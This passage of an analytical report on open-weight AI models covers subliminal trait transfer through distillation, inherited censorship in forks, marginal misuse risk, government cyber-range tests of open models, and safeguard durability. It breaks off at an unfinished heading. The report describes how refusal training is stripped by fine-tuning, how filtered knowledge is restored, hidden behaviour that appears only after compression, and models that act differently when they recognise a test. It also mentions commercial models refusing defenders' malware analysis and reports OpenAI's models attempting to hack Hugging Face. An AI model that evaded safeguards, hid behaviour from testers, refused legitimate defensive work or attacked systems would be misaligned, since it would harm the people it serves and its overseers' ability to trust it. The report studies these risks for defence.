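A model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect for several animals in a small Qwen model.

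The main theory depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Call the base model's weights W and the teacher's weights W + d, where d is the small change that gives it a preference for owls. A student that starts from W and learns to imitate the teacher, even when the training data is only numbers, tends to move partly in the direction d and so picks up the preference. The same change would not have this effect in a model with different starting weights, just as an adapter made for Llama is useless in Qwen.

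Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a student and teacher must share for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They trained thousands of very small students on numbers generated by teachers with that preference and compared them with control students whose teachers lacked it. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, counting only students that beat every control.

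| What teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

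The effect was strong between identical models and weak but real between different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported a more reassuring result with larger models, finding no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

A filter that looks for suspicious words would not stop the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals, and Pythia student models still acquired 40–92% of the preference. The signal was largely in how often each number appeared.

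Whether a fork inherits a hidden trait depends as much on the training method as on the models. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. Using a larger number of distinct examples also strengthened the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had reported the strongest transfer at middle ranks, but Feng and colleagues showed that transfer falls steadily as rank increases when the learning rate is tuned for each rank. LoRA, the cheapest way to make a fork, is therefore also the method most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

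Traits that a model picks up from another model's outputs can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each training prompt began by telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When later prompts began the same way, up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With Qwen's standard instruction instead, about 1% did, fewer than before the training.

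In 2026 the American company CTGT tested whether a model passes on its censorship when it is used to train another. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, then asked the teacher and the students 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, reports that the teacher's scores for Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale in the core political pairs, while each student stayed within 1 point of its base model.

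Several readers replied that the result was obvious because the training data contained nothing about China. CTGT left China out deliberately, to test whether censorship would transfer through unrelated data. The more serious limitation is that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different starting weights, and theory predicts little or no transfer in that case. Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, also overstates the result. CTGT found that an American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs did not pick up its censorship, which doesn't show that censorship can be removed from a Chinese model.

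CTGT next plans to test a Chinese teacher model with a Chinese base model such as Qwen. Many builders could create this pairing unintentionally, because so many forks start from Qwen. Someone who trains one Qwen fork on another fork's answers may be using the same base model for both, and probably LoRA as well.

### Who changes the defaults?

The evidence allows two readings. The first is that the original maker's choices persist because most people never change them. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads in a month, while the original R1 had averaged about 1.5 million a month by May 2026. The comparison is rough because the months differ and downloads don't measure the number of users. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* makes a similar point in its title. Many builders have no reason to care about censorship because it doesn't affect what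 their customers use the model for. For example, a guest who asks Airbnb's Qwen assistant about a refund won't see how it answers questions about Tiananmen.

On the second reading, a fork keeps the maker's values only as long as nobody objects to them. Perplexity changed R1 within weeks of its release, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reasonably treats R1's censorship as removable, but not cleanly. People can also add restrictions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the UAE that censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. Those forks carry the values of whoever adapted them. People can also modify open models to stop them refusing dangerous requests.

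Some democracy activists think this freedom outweighs the risk of inherited censorship. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues this in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who plans a protest overnight with a model on her own laptop. If she used ChatGPT or Claude, the company could read her questions, and a government could demand them or a spy steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

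His argument is strongest on privacy, because a model that inherits a refusal still does not report anyone to the police. It is weaker on the quality of the help. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese model would be more willing to help Gladstein's dissident in Thailand than to help someone with the same plan in China. HRF itself asks what risk comes with a model from a company under an authoritarian government. Its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* welcomed new open-weight models from Meta and NVIDIA as alternatives to the Chinese ones.

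Critics reply that users can't correct behaviour they don't notice. A slanted summary is harder to spot than a blocked website because it looks like any other summary. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can count deleted posts, while only the person who asked sees a refusal. When Rager and colleagues asked R1 to list its forbidden topics, it left out the Chinese political ones, and Perplexity's 1,000 questions did not reveal the behaviour that would return after compression. A developer could also hide behaviour on purpose. The discussion of R1 1776 mentions a 2023 experiment in which researchers built a model whose hidden behaviour appeared only after compression. Semafor reports that US officials fear backdoors in Chinese models, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

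Open weights make hidden behaviour easier to find, since researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models without specifying in advance what to look for. It found a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the pattern and measured how the answers to 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom changed. Outsiders can't run this kind of test on a closed model, and Gladstein's dissident can't run it on her laptop, so she depends on someone having tested the same compressed file in her language.

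## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship, and other people can use the same kind of training to make an open-weight model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some of those people would have found help elsewhere, so a release adds less harm than the total harm people do with the model.

Open release probably adds to the risk in cybersecurity. One open-weight model can now break into simulated company networks about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026, and British officials report that attackers use cheap open models. Nobody has measured how many of those attacks would have happened without open models. The most direct evidence on biological weapons dates from August 2025 and covers a much weaker model than today's best.

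### Comparing a release with what attackers already have

The marginal risk of a release is the difference it makes to expected harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With a newly released model, 30 of those attempts would succeed.

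| What criminals can already use | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 10 | 30 | $20 million |
| The same tools and a well-guarded closed model | 15 | 30 | $15 million |
| The same tools and stolen access to a closed model | 25 | 30 | $5 million |
| The same tools and a slightly weaker open model | 29 | 30 | $1 million |

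The new model is the same in every row, but it adds $20 million of harm where criminals have only ordinary tools and $1 million where they already have a similar open model.

Marginal risk depends on the new model's price as well as its ability. If the model is cheap enough that criminals make 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, then 45 succeed, and the marginal risk over the slightly weaker open model rises from $1 million to $16 million. The marginal risk can also be negative. If companies use the new model to repair their systems and only 20 attempts succeed, the release prevents $9 million of damage.

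*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around this comparison, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

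Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They think researchers disagreed so much partly because their studies covered different steps in assessing risk. For example, a study may show that a model gives out dangerous information without checking whether a web search does too. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which favour open models, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism almost three years later. It finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

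The main objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If every release lets 10% more attacks succeed than the last, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but after twelve releases the number of successful attacks has more than tripled. Two developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other's models. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, or by setting a limit on total risk.

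A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. It recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a new comparison.

### How far open models trail at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. It published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

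AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

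AISI estimated from these results a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to the ranges than to the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model may also have the hacking skill a range requires but stall because it can't manage a long job.

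Open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

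#### Kimi K3 in July

Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026) reported the exact scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

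| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed a cyber range called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The results were preliminary, and the range had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers.

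Closed models improved unusually fast in spring 2026, so a model several months behind them could score less than half as high.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for the low score. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking for Kimi to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model can also limit what open models learn from it. But the test results don't establish that Moonshot trained Kimi on Fable's outputs, and Moonshot's next model was much better at attacking networks.

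#### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
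|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with basic protections; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced: stricter protections; the attacker starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planted route | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

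There were too few attempts to show which model is better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The results do show that both models can sometimes complete a long attack on a network with ordinary protections, although neither range they completed had active defenders or penalised the model for setting off alarms.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, a range that Kimi completes once in ten attempts costs about $420 per success, which is still little for a criminal hoping to collect a ransom.

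Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and published its weights in November, so the lag had hardly changed since July. But open models had become much more dangerous in absolute terms, because the closed models they trailed had improved so much. Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every run they completed. According to Faisal, AISI expects open models to reach that level during 2027.

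#### From capability to added risk

The institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' capabilities without measuring how much help a criminal could get from each. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even though Moonshot reportedly cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi may be more useful than GPT-6.2 Astra to a criminal who can't get past Astra's safeguards.

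The baseline also includes other open models, some of them American. In CAISI's tests, the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 and 40.0 on the hacking benchmarks CVE-Bench and Cybench. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS scored 42.2 and 49.5. A criminal who could not get Kimi K2 Thinking would have lost little by using GPT-OSS, so the marginal risk from Kimi K2 Thinking was probably small.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably added more risk, since AISI describes it as the first open-weight model at its level. How much more depends partly on when another developer would have released an equal model. Moonshot's decision gave attackers three extra months with this level of ability if Zhipu or DeepSeek would have released one three months later, or two extra years if nobody else would have released one until then.

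### OpenAI's worst-case test and biological weapons

Testing a model as its developer released it can greatly understate what attackers could do with it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore acted as attackers before the company released GPT-OSS.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to a web browser, and trained it to solve hacking exercises.

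Wallace and colleagues compared the modified GPT-OSS with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed. GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one biology test but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests and at hacking. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

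OpenAI concluded that GPT-OSS might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not greatly advance them. It compared the model both with its rivals and with a fixed threshold, the company's "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below that level. Using a fixed threshold partly addresses the objection about accumulating risks, because the threshold does not rise when another developer releases a better model.

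The study has several weaknesses. OpenAI was judging its own product. It did not give rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably overstated how much GPT-OSS added. The biology tests mostly measured answers to written questions, and a good answer does not show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. The researchers also found little sign that removing some biology data before training had weakened the model. GPT-OSS did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way.

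The results are also out of date, because the open models in the comparison are from 2025 and the leading open models of December 2026 are far more capable. AISI's newer results can't fill this gap, because they come from cyber tests, and AISI warns against using those to draw conclusions about other abilities. The GPT-OSS study therefore doesn't show whether releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro was safe.

Uncertainty matters more for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks because the possible harm is so large. Suppose a release adds a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, or 1,000 if the added chance is 1 in 1,000. A developer can't tell from a difference of a few points on a written test which estimate is closer to the truth. A developer who takes the higher estimate seriously could reasonably keep the weights private even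 without evidence that anyone has used an open model to make a weapon.

### What attackers have done

Evidence of real cyberattacks is more recent. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Security professionals designed these programs to test systems with the owners' permission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks interrupted services and others gave attackers a foothold in a network. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), one such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on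 the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers presumably sell access mostly to closed models, since attackers can get open ones legally. Martin reports no estimate of how much open models and resellers each contribute. The speed, persistence and thoroughness of the attacks come from the frameworks and agents together, whichever kind of model they use.

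Without that breakdown, nobody can use these attacks to calculate the marginal risk of open release. If attackers broke into 100 organisations with open models but would have broken into 80 of them using resold access to closed models, open release accounts for only the other 20. The true proportion could be much higher than 20%, because a company that sells a closed model can detect resellers and close their accounts, but it can't cut off someone who runs Kimi on rented processors.

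Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so that release can't have started the rise that began in September. Attackers must have been using older open models, resold access or both. They may not have needed anything better, because the NCSC says none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A Lawfare article argued earlier in 2026 that open models were already "extremely useful" for organising parts of a cyberattack. It cited an independent test in which Kimi 2.5 did well on structured tasks but less well at finding and exploiting flaws.

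As the invented numbers in the table above illustrate, a cheap model can greatly increase harm without making any single attack more sophisticated, because criminals attempt many more attacks. This fits the description given by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who says that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

Sceptics had some reason to doubt this. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor, so its uneventful launch is weak evidence of what would follow an open release. As late as September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks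 had not yet risen in line with the record number of software fixes, but two months later the NCSC described a marked rise.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Supporters of open release have two answers. The first is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws several months before attackers get an open model of similar ability. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview. By September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates.

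The evidence supports this argument in part, since the lag exists and some defenders use it. But the lag mainly helps with newly discovered flaws, while the attacks that the NCSC described relied on old ones. If an organisation has left a password exposed for three years, AISI's prediction of better open models in five months is unlikely to make it act. Even a careful hospital may use up the whole lag if it takes five months to test and install an important update.

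The argument also depends on open models staying less capable than closed ones. If an American company released its most capable model to win users from Chinese developers, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. Releasing such a model to set a global standard therefore conflicts with this defence of open release, at least for models that are unusually good at hacking. A company could instead release the weights several months after offering the model through a controlled service, but it might lose some of the builders it hoped to win.

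Second, open models help organisations check their own systems. A bank can run one without sending confidential code to another company, and a hospital can afford to run a cheap one repeatedly. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low prices in AISI's tests are useful to both. Defenders also have an advantage over outside attackers because they can give the model their source code and network plans.

An incident at Hugging Face provides some evidence for this. When OpenAI's models tried to hack into the company in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help stop them, according to The Decoder. The attacking models were closed. However, Hugging Face has exceptional expertise in using open models, so a school or a small manufacturer might not manage the same defence.

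British government teams have used AI to check their own code, though this is evidence about AI models in general, not open ones in particular. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes one team that passed its public code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's findings. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools, then had a model investigate the results. Both methods save work, but they still need people who can tell real flaws from false alarms.

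Repairing a flaw takes even more work. A company has to find every affected machine, test the repair and avoid interrupting its services, while an attacker may need only one machine that the company missed. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely and automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The rise in attacks since September is consistent with his forecast.

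Still, the NCSC says that established security practices would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. An open model could help a small organisation find its exposed passwords and outdated software for a few dollars, but staff would still have to change the passwords and install the updates. An attacker could also use the same model to look for those weaknesses.

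## Can safeguards and oversight last once the weights are public?

A company that runs a closed model can shut an attacker's account and correct the model the same day. Once it publishes the weights, it loses nearly all of that control. Every copy includes the refusals the company trained into the model, but people can remove them, and thousands of "uncensored" versions are already on Hugging Face. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, although someone with the right data could undo the best-studied example of this for less than $100. Hosts and companies that build products on open models can still watch for misuse on their own services, but nobody can monitor a model on a private machine.

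### What a developer gives up

| Protection | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The company decides who may use the model | Nobody needs an account |
| Monitoring | The company can look for suspicious patterns of use | The developer sees only its own customers |
| Filters around the model | Separate programs block some requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
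| Updates | The company replaces the model for everyone | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Recall | The company switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Goes with every copy, but people can remove it |
| Missing knowledge | Absent from the weights | Stays absent until someone supplies it |

Losing monitoring matters because refusals can't replace it. Suppose a criminal splits an attack on a hospital's computers into forty coding questions, each harmless by itself. A company that hosts the model can notice that one account asked all forty. If the criminal runs the model on a private machine, they can ask each question in a new conversation, and the model can't connect them.

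Only protections inside the weights can survive release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many proposed defences work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can use these because it controls the process, but a developer that publishes weights gives up that control and has to build in protection beforehand.

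### Refusals

Developers usually teach refusals late in training. This changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, which is why Perplexity could so easily get R1 to discuss Tiananmen. Refusals of dangerous requests are easy to remove for the same reason.

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with up to about 8 billion weights each. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched through 40 settings, as a patient attacker might. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

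The score measures willingness more than ability, and a small model that agrees to everything may still give bad advice. But the result suggests that refusal training is very unlikely to be a lasting barrier. Claims about hardened models also need outside testing. Developers of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile training. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

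Fine-tuning on harmless data can also sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident. The engineering firm with the 3D printers could have unknowingly published a model with weaker refusals than the one it downloaded.

Refusal training may still stop someone who impulsively asks an unmodified model for help with a scam, but it won't stop someone willing to spend an evening looking for a modified copy.

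### Why uncensored copies are hard to remove

The AI security company 10a Labs counted these copies in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them, which left 12,360 repositories (Hugging Face's term for project pages).

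| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search would also miss a model with an innocent name, and it did not cover other sites such as China's ModelScope.

About 57% of the modified models are built on a Western base model and 38% on a Chinese one. Llama makes up about half of the Western group and Qwen makes up four fifths of the Chinese group, so each is the base for roughly 30% of all the modified models.

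Chinese models' share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's availability, so it may not mean that Chinese models especially attract people who want to remove safeguards. Qwen's share of all new forks also grew greatly over the same period, which supports this explanation. If an American model replaced Qwen as the default, its uncensored copies would probably become the most common too.

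Removing safeguards used to take some knowledge of how models work inside. In late 2025 a free tool automated the process, and the number of new original models with their safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Most producers of uncensored models leave distribution to others. Only 24% also repackage models, while at least 1,011 other accounts compress the originals to run on ordinary computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, stored under other people's accounts in several file formats. Some are on other sites such as Ollama, a registry from which programs can install a model with one command. If Hugging Face deletes the original, these copies remain.

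The number of copies per original varies widely around the average. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, while the other originals average about 1.9 copies each, and some presumably have none. Quick removal could therefore work for an obscure model, but it will usually come too late for a popular one.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could reduce the supply more by acting against them than against hundreds of producers. One of the three has disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies, since 10a Labs collected its data. The company says copies of those models persist elsewhere. Compressing a model is also easy enough that other volunteers could take over. A ban can also remove harmless work. Another of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them are uncensored.

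Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, such as those that generate malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and many are chatbots or tools for processing documents.

AI models sometimes also refuse requests from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's models, it first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

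### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, while data filtering tries to keep the model from learning it. A developer searches the training text for dangerous material, removes it, and trains the model on what remains.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of safeguard lasts longer. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons from the training data for the others.

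The researchers first searched for documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed all of these, or about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many were harmless, since an article about a hospital outbreak can contain two such terms. A less strict filter therefore passed the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which judged their content and cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

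The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the question format whose answers were hardest to guess. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text.

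An obvious weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers included it in the prompt. An agent with a search engine might therefore look up what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search without the model, so the model adds little in such cases. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining fifty papers.

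Adding the rival method to a filtered model blocked this use of supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both hostile fine-tuning and supplied text.

The test was also narrow. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice questions, so they removed the ones other models could guess. The remaining questions still test factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

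### What it costs to undo filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that fine-tuning a model of this size for 10,000 steps takes about 10 hours on a single processor and costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, and those requirements probably stop more people than the price does.

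Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran their own experiment on protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences the way ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are usually small and openly available. The developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already exclude a large amount of viral data from training.

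The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered ones made only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins but 99% of it on other proteins.

Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed at most about $80 of computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the further training took less than half a percent of the computation used in that model's original training.

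The rising cost of undoing the filter gives slight reason for optimism about much larger models. If it cost a hundred times more, the total would be $8,000, which a criminal group could still afford. Filtering therefore works best against people who lack the data or the skill, and it gives little protection once one capable person restores the knowledge and uploads the result. The repackagers that 10a Labs described would then copy that model like any other.

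*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford suggest that a closed developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one at reasonable cost, instead of training twice from scratch. They expect that adding this material would remain quite expensive for an attacker, but the results for protein models give some reason to doubt that.

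An open-weight developer could make the same division by publishing the filtered weights and offering the complete model only through a service with account checks. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to get two versions, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, then deletes that part from the public copy.

Censors can also use filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and that more advanced ones can remove whole viewpoints. Anyone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. If DeepSeek had removed every account of the Tiananmen massacre from R1's training data, Perplexity would have had to teach the model that history first.

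### Kimi K3.1 Pro: what did Moonshot's cuts achieve?

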